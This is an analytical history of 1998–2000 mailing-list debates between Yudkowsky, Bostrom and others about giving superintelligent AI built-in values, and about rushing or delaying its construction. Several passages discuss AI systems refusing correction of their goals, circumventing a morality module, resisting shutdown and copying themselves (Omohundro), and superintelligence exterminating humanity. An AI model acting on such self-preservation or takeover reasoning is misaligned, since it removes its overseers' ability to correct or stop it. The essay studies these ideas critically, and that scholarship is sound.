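The science fiction writer Damien Broderick started the argument on the list. Broderick (1998), in *AI Prime Directive*, called the instruction "really silly" and thought it relied too much on human understanding and consistency. He said nobody had ever taken Asimov's laws seriously, least of all Asimov, who used them because their contradictions made good stories. He recommended the novels of John Sladek, whose robots always escape such restraints.

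Yudkowsky replied that people did take Asimov's laws seriously. Asimov had written that AI researchers sometimes told him the laws would be a good guide, and Yudkowsky worried that investors, marketers and managers would want them too. He thought the restraints drove the robots in Sladek's fiction mad, but that readers would conclude that robots need more restraints.

Broderick then asked how any mortal could know in advance what another mind, or the same mind later, would regard as arbitrary or illogical. Someone who believes the Earth is flat thinks it illogical to keep walking towards the horizon, but it makes sense once he learns the Earth is round.

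Yudkowsky answered that he had never called the directive easy, or even achievable. He only wanted people to try to follow it, and never to violate it deliberately. He suggested a new wording that began "No damn coercions and no damn lies". Under this version, programmers should also check the AI's reasoning about goals three times and make sure it knows that it is fallible, but otherwise let it make up its own mind. The new wording is easier to follow, because programmers know when they are lying or imposing a goal, even if they cannot tell whether the goal is arbitrary. It doesn't fully answer Broderick, since programmers still have to decide what to teach the AI, and their opinions will influence that choice.

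Another member, Hara Ra, objected that coercion works, because evolution would otherwise have eliminated it. A rat that has eaten bad food never eats that food again. This is a fair example of a useful built-in reaction, but Yudkowsky was worried about machines that, unlike rats, can rewrite their own brains.

Lorrey proposed a single rule, that the AI should first work out which choice best serves its own long-term rational self-interest. He expected it to behave well without further rules, because he thought the choices that benefit oneself most in the long run also harm others least. That is often true of a shopkeeper, who needs his customers to come back, but it is much less likely to be true of a superintelligence that can take whatever it wants.

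Yudkowsky had a different objection. He argued that if the AI could not think of Lorrey's rule by logic alone, the rule was a coercion and would drive the AI insane, no matter how well it worked for humans. He wanted no basic rules, "not even to serve the truth". He would allow self-interest only as a rule of thumb that the AI could override.

Lorrey insisted that an AI needed at least one primary goal, or it would be as unproductive as someone living off a trust fund. Yudkowsky replied that the programmer did not have to force this goal on it. He said he was speaking as a computer programmer, not a moral philosopher. He added that Lorrey's altruism was exactly what he feared, because moral altruism had done more damage than greed and stupidity.

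The next day Yudkowsky conceded part of Lorrey's point in a reply to another member. He wrote that an AI without goals would do nothing, so it needs at least one from the start. But that goal has to be one the AI could have come up with itself, it has to rest on non-circular reasons, and the AI has to be able to reconsider it.

This test is hard to apply because what a mind can come up with depends on what it already accepts. An AI that values human life can easily work out that it should not poison a reservoir, but an AI that values nothing cannot, however intelligent it is. So a rule may be a coercion in one AI even though another would easily reach it on its own.

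### The exchange with Bostrom in December 1998

Bostrom wanted to build in the values that the Prime Directive excluded. On 4 December he granted that the human desire to survive might be an arbitrary result of evolution, but he wrote that the laws of physics may be arbitrary too, and that this does not make them less real. He also found it unsurprising that the meaning of "good", a word in a human language, has something to do with human concerns.

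Yudkowsky answered that he feared human morality was wrong, not just arbitrary. He imagined someone 500 years earlier using the same argument to defend a flat Earth, saying that "real" and "true" are also words in a human language. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks human opinion settles what is right. But travellers and astronomers could point to evidence against a flat Earth, and Yudkowsky offered no comparable evidence that human survival is bad.

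They then argued about what people should build. Bostrom thought a superintelligence might know what is good without caring about it, so he wanted to give it strong moral drives and link them to a moral system that places great value on human survival. He also wanted to make sure that AIs would be kind to humans and allow them to upload, whether or not this was moral.

Yudkowsky rejected all of this on 6 December. He asked what would happen if an AI that could recognise good and bad by itself reached conclusions that conflicted with the values people had given it. He thought it might try to remove the source of the conflict, and he would want to be far away if it did.

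Yudkowsky also challenged Bostrom to define "human". If the definition required a living biological brain, an AI that had to keep humans alive might forbid people to upload, because their copies would not count as human. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI would even forbid them to relieve their boredom, and they would live on, screaming, for billions of years. He said he would prefer a quick death.

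Yudkowsky also described what might happen if errors in the starting goals compounded. With luck, he thought, people would end up in a world of insane genies that obey every order, and otherwise in a hell beyond anything they could imagine. In a draft that he quoted in March 1999, he wrote that a small error in the goal system "can amplify itself because you won't want to change it back". For example, if an AI's goal shifts from helping people to pleasing them, it will judge any proposed correction by how much the correction pleases people, and may well refuse it. This explains why an error would last, but the error would grow only if later changes made it worse.

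Yudkowsky estimated a 1% chance that coercions could lead to paradise when the alternative was extermination. Even then, he wrote, people would have to ban the enhancement of human intelligence or impose the same coercions on themselves. He thought imposing them on humans would make success another 100 times less likely, leaving one chance in 10,000. He gave no calculation for either figure, so they show how confident he was but add no evidence. He compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop or divert.

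Finally, he told Bostrom that making sure AIs were kind to humans would be as immoral as torturing children to death, but "with a much higher certainty of evil".

Bostrom (1998) replied the next day. He admitted that getting the values wrong might be fatal, but he thought the endless suffering Yudkowsky described was unlikely, and that people could make it less likely still. For example, they could let democratic decisions by humans or their descendants overrule the AI's other laws. He also thought a superintelligence could work out what people mean by words like "good" and how they intend those words to apply. People would therefore not have to define every term, but they would have to make the AI want to live by the result. He proposed climbing into the truck's driver's seat as early as possible, before it picked up speed.

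A right to vote is a good answer to a rigid definition, because people trapped by it could change the rules. But an AI with a bad definition of "human" might also have a bad definition of who can vote. Bostrom's other suggestion, that the AI should rely on its own understanding of what people mean, does more to solve the problem.

### Engineering objections and the moral objection

Yudkowsky mostly gave Bostrom engineering arguments, which should worry even people who care only about human survival. He made this explicit on 7 December, telling another member that even people who wanted to protect themselves should keep the Singularity simple and direct. He thought trying to coerce it would "put us in hell".

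Billy Brown, a programmer on the list, supported him on this point. Brown (1998) wrote that no group of humans could impose lasting constraints on such a complex system if it could modify itself. But he concluded that people should instead build a program that has a single goal, stops when it achieves it, lacks full self-awareness and cannot rewrite itself while running. They could use it as a tool, including for writing better AIs.

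Yudkowsky was delighted with Brown's first point ("I finally found someone sane!") but rejected the tool because he thought there was a basic trade-off between usefulness and predictability. His example was EURISKO, an earlier AI program that learned which of its own rules of thumb worked best and that, he wrote, would collapse without the ability to watch and improve itself. This is a serious practical difficulty, but Yudkowsky expected only a 1% chance of success from controlling a seed AI, so it is odd that he dismissed a safer kind of machine for being less useful.

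On 9 December, Brown (1998) described how built-in morality would fail. A seed AI would consist of at least several hundred thousand lines of code, and programmers cannot write even simple programs without bugs. If the module containing the AI's morality stayed the same while the rest of the AI changed, the module would eventually break, or the AI would get around it. If the module changed too, it would change unpredictably. The AI might also realise that people were trying to control its mind, and object.

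Brown was responding to Bostrom's suggestion that people choose the AI's values so that it would not want to hurt anyone, which would make coercion unnecessary. Brown's point about bugs applies to this proposal too, but his point about getting around the module does not, because an AI that wants to spare humans has no motive to defeat the part of itself that makes it want to.

List members also discussed whether conflicting goals would be so harmful. In an exchange with Brown, Hanson pointed out that AI researchers had already written many programs with conflicting goals, using an executive module to settle the conflicts. These programs show that conflict need not ruin a machine, but not what would happen if the machine could also rewrite its executive module.

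Yudkowsky's moral objection is different. It assumes that a superintelligence is certain to discover what is right and do it. Guaranteeing kindness to humans then changes nothing if kindness is right, and forces the superintelligence to do wrong if it isn't. The guarantee can therefore do harm but no good, which may be why Yudkowsky was more certain that such a guarantee was evil than that torture was. This argument depends on the convergence claim.

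Bostrom gave two answers to the moral objection. First, people should make sure they survive, even if this is slightly immoral, simply because they want to. He said Yudkowsky was asking too much if he wanted people to engineer their own martyrdom in cold blood. Second, kindness would be a "moral insurance policy". Little would be lost by keeping humans alive, since the universe has enough resources to do so. But if human life turned out to have great moral value and people had let a superintelligence destroy it, he said, the result would be hundreds of times worse than what Hitler did.

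Yudkowsky's own estimates seem to favor keeping humans as insurance. In a message that Paul Hughes quoted, he gave a 98% probability that the Singularity is a good thing, but only 40% that human awareness is. Suppose the 40% is the chance that humans have value. Let *C* be the moral loss from keeping them if they have no value, and *L* the moral loss from destroying them if they do. Keeping them is then the better choice if 0.4 × *L* is greater than 0.6 × *C*, which means *L* must be more than one and a half times *C*. If keeping humans takes a tiny share of the universe's resources, *L* is probably far larger than that.

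He could have replied that a superintelligence would make the same calculation and buy the insurance itself, but this again assumes that the superintelligence cares about what is right. The moral objection therefore adds nothing for someone who doubts the convergence claim, while the warning about bad definitions is as serious for that person as for Yudkowsky.

### Bostrom's proposal of February 1999

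The dispute returned in February 1999, when list members discussed an FAQ that suggested giving posthuman minds a moral code. Brown called this mind control, but Bostrom compared it with raising children. Responsible parents, he argued, pass on their values and so help decide what kind of person will exist, which is different from forcing new values on an adult who already has others. He also thought the AI would not feel trapped, just as knowing that evolution gave them their survival instinct does not make people try to get rid of it.

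Bostrom did not want to prevent the AI from thinking about morality, or even from changing its fundamental values, but he expected that it would not want to change them. He later explained the term "fundamental value" by describing a simple robot on a computer screen. The robot has a list that assigns a number to every possible state of its world. It simulates all its possible actions ten moves ahead and follows the sequence that leads to the highest number. A more advanced version could also set itself subgoals, and change them whenever another route looked better. But its fundamental values would still be the numbers on the list, and it would have no reason to change them when planning.

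On 24 February Bostrom put a version of this proposal to Yudkowsky. People would start the AI off with respect for human rights as a fundamental value and leave it free to think about moral questions. Once it was intelligent enough to avoid stupid mistakes, they would give it full control over its own motivations. If there was an objective morality, the AI should then discover it and change its values to match. Bostrom wanted coercions only for early AIs that did not fully understand what they were doing, such as a cleaning robot that shuts down when it is about to fall down the stairs.

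Bostrom proposed giving the AI respect for human rights as a starting goal. Yudkowsky accepted this, saying, "As a rational outcome of the debate, I'd be happy." But he would have much preferred to give the AI knowledge that led it to respect human rights. He feared that an AI with the starting goal might also work out its own version of that goal and give it a different priority, and that even such a trivial conflict might drive it insane.

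Yudkowsky and Bostrom could agree on the design because Yudkowsky expected the AI to reason its way from its starting values to the true ones, while Bostrom expected it to keep its starting values. Bostrom told Brown that he expected this on the same day.

Yudkowsky was also less opposed to safeguards than his December messages suggest. In the March 1999 draft, he told the AI to keep its precautions forever, or for as long as it could, and not to imagine conditions for dropping them before it became a Power. He admitted this came "perilously close" to an absolute command, but planned to explain the reasons for it. He said he had adopted a similar rule himself, so that nothing could persuade him to wipe out humanity for its atoms. He reasoned that the chance of doing so by mistake, and the harm it would cause, outweighed any benefit. He expected the rule to lapse in a superintelligence, because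 the reason for it would no longer apply.

The same month, Bostrom asked Yudkowsky whether he objected to superhuman minds wiping out humanity. Yudkowsky said he was content to let them judge for themselves but would actively oppose any attempt. He reasoned that any mind intelligent enough to do it without making a horrible mistake should be able to succeed despite his opposition.

Brown still doubted that anyone could predict where built-in values would lead, and imagined an AI that starts with the rule that harming humans is wrong, extends it to all living things, and blows up McDonald's to save the cows. Bostrom answered that people could give the AI an explicit desire to interpret its values as its makers intended. When Brown said that the AI would eventually want to improve its goal system, Bostrom asked by what standard it would judge the improvement.

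A superintelligence that wanted to follow its makers' intentions would not blow up restaurants to protect cows, since nobody who wrote the rule meant that. Those intentions would help less with questions the makers had never considered, such as whether someone who has replaced half her brain with electronics still has human rights, because the makers might not have intended anything about such a person.

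### What starting values risk and what they protect

The strength of Bostrom's proposal is that people can accept it without first settling whether the convergence claim is true:

| | Start with respect for human rights | Start without given values |
|---|---|---|
| **The convergence claim is true** | The AI discovers what is right and acts on it, perhaps after some delay | The AI discovers what is right and acts on it |
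| **The convergence claim is false** | The AI probably goes on respecting human rights | The AI acts on whatever goals it happens to acquire, and nothing protects humans |

Starting values do little harm if the convergence claim is true, and they are the only protection anyone has if it is false. So even someone fairly confident in the claim has a reason to include them. Yudkowsky gave a 1% chance that coercions could replace extermination with paradise, which is already a lot when everyone's life is at stake.

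The table leaves out the possibility that programmers try to build in respect for human rights and get it slightly wrong. This could be worse than giving the AI no values at all. A machine with a faulty goal of protecting people might keep them alive and miserable, which a machine with some unrelated goal would have little reason to do. Suppose the difference in value between extinction and endless suffering is ten times the difference between paradise and extinction. A 0.1% chance of turning extinction into endless suffering then cancels out a 1% chance of turning it into paradise. This is the best argument against starting values, and it does not depend on objective morality. Its strength depends on the probability of such a mistake, which Bostrom thought was low.

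Another objection is that starting values might prevent the AI from discovering moral truth, or from acting on it. Bostrom's own account of fundamental values makes this plausible, because an AI that does not want to change its values might keep respecting human rights even after learning that something else matters more.

But defenders of the convergence claim can't use this objection, because the claim would be false if respect for human rights could permanently stop a superintelligence. The day after accepting Bostrom's proposal, Yudkowsky wrote that superintelligences would not "pay much attention" to the goals they started with. He could still say that such goals might damage a young AI before it became superintelligent, but that is an engineering worry, and he had just agreed that the design was acceptable.

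One could defend the weaker claim that minds starting without goals find moral truth while minds starting with human values get stuck, but one would have to explain why an empty starting point is the right one. When people revised their moral views about slavery, for example, they started from values such as sympathy and fairness.

Starting values would also do harm only where they conflict with moral truth. If it is right to respect human rights, an AI does no wrong by being unable to stop respecting them. An AI stuck with its starting values would therefore do wrong mainly if the right thing to do were to sacrifice humanity, which is the case that made the early view so extreme. Someone who thinks this case is unlikely has little reason to worry about an AI getting stuck.

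Yudkowsky said that doing what is right had become his own fundamental value, after survival, serving humanity and bringing about the Singularity. Bostrom replied that "do what is right" sounded almost like "do what is the best thing to do", which is empty. Yudkowsky answered that the goal did make a difference, because he would give up on the Singularity if he thought it was wrong. This shows that the goal can overrule others, but an AI that started with only this goal and had no views about right and wrong would have no guidance on what to do. If it also started with respect for human rights, it would at least have something to act on while it looked for the truth.

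### The AI that maximises joy

On 26 February, two days after accepting Bostrom's proposal, Yudkowsky explained why he still preferred to leave starting goals out. He compared the joy-maximising AI that he attributed to Bostrom with his own, which has an interim goal system and pursues joy only because joy is probably good. Both AIs have precautions such as "You are fallible" and "Don't harm humans". In the joy-maximiser, these are absolute statements, extra goals or special code, while in Yudkowsky's AI they are rules of thumb with reasons attached.

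The two AIs make almost the same choices until they redesign their goal systems. Yudkowsky had just realised that goals could be stored shortcuts, so an AI might not need a separate goal system. His AI can express its reasons for pursuing joy in the new format, so it carries on much as before. If it fails to do this in time, it shuts down.

The joy-maximiser may conclude that its starting goal was a product of the old, badly designed system, and leave it untranslated. It might then keep running on its remaining coercions, and perhaps build new goals from knowledge that nobody had selected for that purpose. Yudkowsky had no idea what it would do after that. He added that each AI would have asked for advice before changing its goal system if its designer had done his job properly.

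The comparison is biased towards his own design. He lets his AI translate its reasons before it switches to the new system, but claims that a bare starting goal cannot be translated. An AI that wants joy has good reason to make sure that its successor wants joy too. Bostrom's simple robot, for instance, could copy its list of numbers into a new program. The comparison also uses joy as the goal, whereas Bostrom had just proposed respect for human rights in an AI that is free to think about morality.

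The robot's list is useful only as long as the new program describes the world in the same way as the old one. If the old program recognised joy by a certain pattern in the brain, and the new one describes minds quite differently, the AI has to decide what the old pattern was supposed to represent. An AI that knows why its makers cared about joy has a better chance of deciding correctly.

Bostrom thought a superintelligence would need goals, because he understood intelligent behaviour as purposeful action. A military commander may feel no emotion, but he still has to know that he is trying to defeat the enemy. Even a machine that doesn't store its goals in a separate place steers towards some outcomes and away from others, and people have to live with the results.

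### The warnings that survived

Yudkowsky opposed Asimov's laws even after he stopped believing that machines would find moral truth. In July 1999 he was still referring people to the Prime Directive to learn why such laws are "a really, really bad idea". When he moved on to Friendly AI, he kept this view but no longer concluded that programmers should leave human values out. According to its abstract, *Creating Friendly AI* describes the design features needed to make an AI benevolent.

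His warning about definitions doesn't depend on the early view, because it assumes nothing about moral truth. It applies whenever a powerful machine pursues a goal that differs from what its makers meant. His warning that an AI won't try to correct an error in its own goals doesn't depend on the early view either. Both were originally reasons to impose no values, but they became reasons to choose values carefully and make sure people can correct them.

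Omohundro (2008) extended the concern to goals that look harmless. He argued that, without special precautions, a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. If so, leaving out human values does not avoid the danger, because any goal may give an AI reasons to harm people.

Yudkowsky came to hold much the same view. He challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to deny a list of propositions, which Caplan (2016) reproduced. The first includes the statement that "AIs are not automatically nice", and Caplan agreed with that much. The next is about a machine that makes paperclips and does not hate humans, but can use their atoms. In 1998, Yudkowsky had trusted superintelligences to use human atoms only if doing so was right.

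Yudkowsky later worked with Bostrom on the problem they had argued about. The abstract of their joint paper, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, lists among the ethical issues how to ensure that thinking machines "do not harm humans and other morally relevant beings".

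## The argument that haste was best whatever one valued

Yudkowsky had another reason for building a superintelligence quickly that did not depend on objective morality. He expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity within a few decades unless a superintelligence arrived first. If so, even someone who cared only about staying alive should want a superintelligence as soon as possible. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his March 1999 message to the list, in which he said his hurry had "nothing whatsoever to do with the meaning of life". He was sure that humanity would create a Singularity if it survived, but he thought delay made it more likely that humanity would wipe itself out first.

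### The race with nanotechnology

Yudkowsky feared the kind of nanotechnology that Drexler had described, with machines that build things atom by atom and can copy themselves. In January 1999 he predicted that its first applications would be entirely destructive. Either researchers would naively publish their results and somebody would reduce the Earth to "grey goo", a mass of self-copying machines that consumes everything, or the threat of nanotechnology would provoke a nuclear war. Brown thought this too pessimistic and replied that the Foresight Institute, Drexler's organisation, had put a lot of thought into avoiding grey goo.

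Three days later Yudkowsky explained that the danger came from nanotechnology starting out primitive. He thought somebody who acquired a perfect version all at once could take over the world without much fuss, but crude versions would lead to competition and to wars fought with half-finished weapons. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he argued that nuclear weapons have built-in limitations that make war unlikely, and that nanoweapons lack them. But he admitted that he found it hard to imagine the specific course of events and could not find any account of what nanotechnology could do at each stage.

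In August 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that when he imagined the future without himself in it, nanotechnological war came first, then AI, then uploading. He tried to speed up AI because it was the first desirable item in that sequence. If uploading had come first, he said, he would have been "a big uploading fan" and treated AI as a toy.

The *Plan* gives his guesses at when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others came first: 2010 for nanotechnology, 2020 for AI and 2040 for uploading. To catch up with nanotechnology, AI therefore had to arrive ten years sooner than he guessed, and uploading, which was harder to accelerate, thirty years sooner. He set 2010 as the target for a seed AI and thought 2005 would be better.

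### The estimates of March 1999

On 25 March 1999 Yudkowsky gave the list his estimates, which den Otter quoted in his reply. He put humanity's chance of making it at 30% at most, and probably less. He thought the most realistic date for a seed AI was 2020, but he expected nanotechnological war before 2015. His own AI project, Elisson, might succeed in 2006 at best, and the war could come as early as 2003.

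Later that day Yudkowsky added that humanity's treatment by the Powers was a coin flip, but that this chance was about ten times larger than that of all other happy outcomes combined. He did not say whether the 30% already included the coin flip. If 30% was only the chance of reaching a superintelligence, humanity's chance of surviving both dangers was 15%. If the 30% covered both, he must have thought the chance of reaching a superintelligence was about 60%.

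The forecasts that gave dates failed. Nobody fought a nanotechnological war before 2015, or had the weapons to fight one. The *Plan* missed its target of 2005 to 2010, and no seed AI had grown into a superintelligence by 2020. In October 2000 a member of the list had already called it foolish to predict that an intelligence explosion would happen before a given time, since it might come in 2020, in 2520 or the next day.

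Humanity's survival doesn't refute the 30% estimate, because things with a 30% chance often happen. The failed nanotechnology forecast weakens the argument for haste more than the failed AI forecast does, because nanotechnology set the deadline, and without a deadline there is much less reason to accept a gamble at even odds.

### Den Otter's case for waiting

Den Otter agreed that the future was dangerous but drew the opposite conclusion. In his reply to the estimates, he wrote that Yudkowsky overestimated nanotechnology, which he called "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", and underestimated the Powers. He considered any Power other than himself an unacceptable threat, because he would be completely at its mercy. He wanted to escape to Mars or elsewhere in space, continue research on uploading there, and delay the Singularity at almost any cost until he could transcend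 in person. He argued that staying alive was always a good decision, if only because it leaves time to think about questions such as whether morality is objective.

Yudkowsky answered that the chance of a Mars colony was effectively zero, and asked why he should help build one if only den Otter was going to transcend. He argued that if only one human could ever become a Power, everybody would try to sabotage everybody else. Den Otter's chance would then start at one in six billion and could never rise above one in a hundred. Yudkowsky concluded that den Otter had a better chance of getting whatever he wanted by creating an AI as fast as possible, almost regardless of how likely AIs were to be hostile.

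In July 1999 Yudkowsky listed what it would take for everyone to upload together. He thought the average person would be able to upload by about 2060. Until then, somebody would have to stop nanotechnological war for 45 years, prevent him from writing an AI for 40, and keep dictators from uploading themselves for 20. He considered this about as feasible as ending all war and drug use. But one of these obstacles was his own determination to build an AI, so his own haste was part of his argument that nobody could wait.

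Yudkowsky's best argument against den Otter was about what happens to a person who becomes a Power. Both thought that human emotions were products of evolution that a Power could discard. In September 1999 Yudkowsky pointed out that den Otter made an exception for selfishness without giving a reason. In January 2000 he added that if becoming a Power might destroy den Otter's concern for others, it might equally destroy his concern for himself, and that an uploaded den Otter might overwrite himself with something more efficient.

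Yudkowsky argued that if den Otter's motives could survive the change, people could use the same method to create a reliably benevolent AI. This removes den Otter's reason for preferring an uploaded human to an AI, but weakens the argument for haste. If a mind's starting motives can last, the people who build it can influence how it treats them, and it may be worth taking time to get those motives right.

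By March 2000 den Otter had become more moderate. He compared superhuman AI to Russian roulette and wanted to keep it as a last resort, for instance if grey goo was already eating the planet. He was happy for Yudkowsky to continue his research, but thought the final steps should wait until it was clear that uploading and escape into space would not work. This proposal is much harder to dismiss than the Mars colony, because it would not stop the research, but it still requires every group able to build an AI to hold back.

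### One best action under every value

Yudkowsky (2000) reopened the debate on 12 March with a new proposal in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*. He wrote that if some force determines the ultimate goals of every sufficiently advanced mind, people can do nothing about it, whether the mind starts as a human or an AI. If no such force exists, it should be possible to build a mind that follows its original instructions "for lack of anything better to do". He called this mind a Sysop, after the system operator who runs a computer network. It would let everyone upload and improve themselves while preventing them from harming one another.

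Den Otter thought the proposal contradicted Yudkowsky's own doctrine, since a rule against harming others assumes that its author already knows what is right. But den Otter overlooked the words "for lack of anything better to do", which meant that the Sysop would drop the rule if it discovered a true goal. He also asked who would monitor the Sysop, and said that a simple glitch could change its mind even if there were no true goals to discover. Yudkowsky answered that an intelligent, self-improving AI should teach itself to overcome programming errors and even hardware faults. When den Otter objected that this works only if the AI's makers get the basics right, Yudkowsky offered only a personal assurance, "I'll answer for that".

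On 14 March Yudkowsky claimed that one set of actions was correct under "all three major supergoals", and on 18 March he named these as selfishness, altruism and Externalism. An egoist wants to live, an altruist wants everyone to live, and an Externalist, in Yudkowsky's sense, wants to serve whatever goal is objectively true. All of them lose if a war destroys humanity first. Yudkowsky told den Otter that he was asking him only to see that selfishness led to the same action, not to give it up.

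Yudkowsky compared the choice to two boxes. By his estimate, the first, a Sysop, offered at least a 30% chance of survival, while the second, uploading without a Sysop, offered any given person no more than 0.1%. He considered everything else irrelevant, including people's reluctance to give up control. When a member called sayke raised the loss of personal control, Yudkowsky replied that nobody controls their own neurons either, and that keeping control just means using the tool most likely to work.

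The 0.1% comes from an argument about den Otter's plan to upload a group of people together. Yudkowsky thought it physically implausible that they could all become Powers at the same moment. If only one person in a group of a thousand can ascend, and all are equally likely to, each has a 0.1% chance. Den Otter accepted this if there can be only one, but said that 0.1% control over a situation is better than none. He added that he was competing with a small financial and technological elite, not with all of humanity.

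Yudkowsky assumed that the first Power in the uploading box would leave nothing for anybody else, but he allowed for a Power in the Sysop box that treats others well. If the first uploaded human had a 20% chance of treating the others well, each member would have about a 20% chance of a good outcome. Yudkowsky could defend applying different standards by saying that programmers can choose a Sysop's instructions, while nobody designed den Otter's motives. But then the 30% depends on how well the programmers do their work.

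Yudkowsky admitted that he had made up the 30% figure, though he was willing to defend a range of 10% to 70%. He thought anything higher was ruled out by the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why there is no sign of other civilisations in such a large universe, which suggests that something stops most of them. He also thought nobody knew enough to go below 10%, since that would mean being more than 90% sure either that programmers cannot give an AI stable goals of their choosing, or that hostile goals would override them.

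That is a reason for modesty, but it does not give a lower bound. Someone who knows nothing about a lock with three dials cannot name a reason to be 90% sure that any particular setting is wrong, yet his chance of opening it is still tiny. In January 2004 Yudkowsky himself criticised this kind of estimate. He objected to calling a number a probability without a theory good enough to calculate it, and to dividing probability evenly between outcomes just because one cannot tell which is likelier. He called such reasoning "yet another excuse for not knowing how to build a Friendly AI".

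The claim about selfishness also runs into trouble with Yudkowsky's own figures. On 18 March he described AI as a gamble with a 10% to 70% chance of getting 10⁴⁷ particles to compute with. Uploading was a gamble with a chance between 0.0000001% and 0.1% of getting 10⁵⁶. An egoist who wants as many particles as possible should multiply each prize by its probability:

| | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
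|---|---|---|
| AI | 10⁴⁶ | 7 × 10⁴⁶ |
| Uploading | 10⁴⁷ | 10⁵³ |

Uploading is the better gamble even if its probability is as low as possible and AI's is as high as possible. AI is better only for an egoist who cares much more about surviving with a decent share than about getting everything. Den Otter seems to have been such an egoist. Asked to choose between a guaranteed six-billionth of the Solar System and a one-in-six-billion chance of all of it, he chose the guaranteed share. So the argument had some force against him, but not against every selfish person.

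### The case against delay

*The Singularitarian Principles* gives further reasons for not waiting. The main one, which appears under the heading "Solidarity" and in Yudkowsky's posts of 1998 and 1999, is that sooner or later someone will create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and people can only choose which comes first. Yudkowsky favored the superintelligence because it could at least have a conscience, whereas a weapon is blindly destructive. He saw no point in leaving the problem to a later generation, since it would face the same options and many people now alive would die of old age in the meantime. He also argued that the force needed to cause a long delay would drive the research into secret laboratories, probably those of rogue states or terrorists.

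He did not try to stop nanotechnology because of another principle, "Nonsuppression". Some people think nanotechnology will save the world and AI will destroy it, and others think the reverse. If each side sabotages the other, both lose to people with less foresight. A ban in the democracies would leave the technology to dictators, and a law against nanotechnology would probably expand to cover AI. He also thought humans cannot trust themselves to know which technologies to suppress. For example, AI hardware might need nanotechnology research.

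These are reasonable objections to stopping other people by force, but they do not show that someone building an AI should finish it before he knows how to make it safe. He can delay his own project without passing a law or sabotaging anyone, although a less careful group might then overtake him.

Whether holding back is worth that risk depends on what he can achieve in the meantime. Let *s* be humanity's chance of surviving a superintelligence built now, *t* its chance if people first spend some years on safety, and *q* the chance that nothing else destroys humanity during those years. Waiting is better for survival if *q* × *t* is greater than *s*.

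Suppose, with invented numbers, that five years of safety work would raise the chance of surviving a superintelligence from 50% to 70%, and that other dangers have a 3% chance of destroying humanity each year. The chance of getting through the five years is 0.97⁵, or about 86%. Waiting therefore gives a survival chance of 0.86 × 0.70, or about 60%, compared with 50% for building now. If safety work achieves nothing, the chance of surviving a superintelligence stays at 50%, and waiting lowers the overall chance to 0.86 × 0.50, or about 43%.

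If safety work brings the same benefit, haste becomes the better choice once the other dangers exceed about 6.5% a year. Yudkowsky's own estimates come close to this. A 30% chance of humanity lasting from 1999 until a seed AI in 2020 means a risk of about 5.6% a year if the danger was constant, and waiting would then give a 52% chance. If the danger began only in 2003, the risk was about 6.8% a year and waiting would give 49%. But he expected the danger to rise sharply once nanotechnology arrived, so a delay at that point could be much worse than these averages imply.

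A difference of one or two percentage points cannot support a confident recommendation when the inputs are guesses. The *Plan* rules out this method of comparing futures for decisions where small changes in the model change the advice. Yudkowsky thought the rule did not apply here because he assumed that safety work would achieve almost nothing.

In September 1998 Yudkowsky wrote that the forces inside a Singularity depend much more on external factors than on initial conditions, and that trying to control it would leave "a world scoured bare" before the transcendence came anyway. On this view, nobody can improve humanity's chance of survival, and every year of waiting only adds risk. Yudkowsky had already abandoned part of this view in his Sysop proposal of March 2000. He wrote that people would win if they could create a Sysop with stable goals of their choosing, which makes survival depend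 partly on whether they learn how to do that.

The idea of Friendly AI contradicted the assumption. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* quotes a passage from October 2000 in which the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) said that its proposed design would be friendly to humanity, and that the Institute would not exist if it did not believe this. It still expected to finish between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Yudkowsky had begun to treat design as decisive before he stopped hurrying. He described that later change of mind in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008).

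One can also accept part of the argument about nanotechnology without accepting the need for haste. The same post quotes Bostrom, who argued in 2002 that a superintelligence would help people defend themselves against nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to reduce the dangers of superintelligence. This is a good reason to want superintelligence first, but it is a reason to build one before it is safe only if nanotechnology is about to arrive.

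### When the values recommend different actions

As long as safety work was useless, Yudkowsky's readiness to sacrifice humanity made little difference to his plans. He would have hurried to build an AI whether he wanted to serve the true goal or to save everyone's life. He could also defend the project to people who found the Shiva-Singularity repellent. A message from den Otter dated 18 March 2000 quotes him as saying that people cannot avoid confronting the chance that AIs will wipe them out, and that the sooner they confront it, the less likely something else is to wipe them out first.

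If safety work is useful, the best choice depends on which of the three values one holds. With the numbers above, an altruist should wait, because waiting raises humanity's chance of survival from 50% to 60%. The *Principles* puts the death toll from all causes at 150,000 people a day, which comes to about 274 million over five years, or less than 5% of the six billion alive at the time. Even counting these deaths, the average person's chance of surviving is about 57% with waiting, still better than 50%.

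Egoists would disagree with one another. A healthy twenty-year-old should wait, but someone with a one-in-three chance of dying of old age within five years should want the AI now, because she has only a 40% chance of surviving if people wait.

An Externalist who accepts the convergence claim should also want superintelligence built now. He believes that any superintelligence will do what is right, so he only needs humanity to survive until it builds one. In this example, building now makes that certain, while waiting lowers the chance to 86%. The extra chance of human survival matters to him only if survival is right, and in that case he expects the superintelligence to protect humans without any safety work.

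Yudkowsky's plans for a disaster show the same order of priorities. If nanotechnology came before AI, the *Plan* called for survival stations in space, so that at least part of the species would live through the resulting war. His reason was that if intelligence survived anywhere in the Solar System, someone would eventually write an AI, whereas an altruist would build the stations for the sake of the people in them.

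Yudkowsky's readiness to sacrifice humanity also affected which questions he thought worth asking. In August 1999 he wrote that it was "not my job" to care whether AIs replaced humans or uploaded them, and that the first superintelligences would decide. He would have opposed both anyone who tried to program human extinction into an AI and anyone who insisted on human survival at all costs. Someone who needed humanity to survive would have had a strong motive to look for ways to improve its odds, but Yudkowsky had much less of one, and in 1999 he was advising other people not to try.

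## How the belief was given up, 2000 to 2004

Yudkowsky gave up the early view in stages over about four years. Most of the stages can be dated from documents written at the time, but the evidence for his reasons comes largely from what he later wrote about himself, briefly in 2004 and at length in 2008.

### A fallback in case nothing mattered

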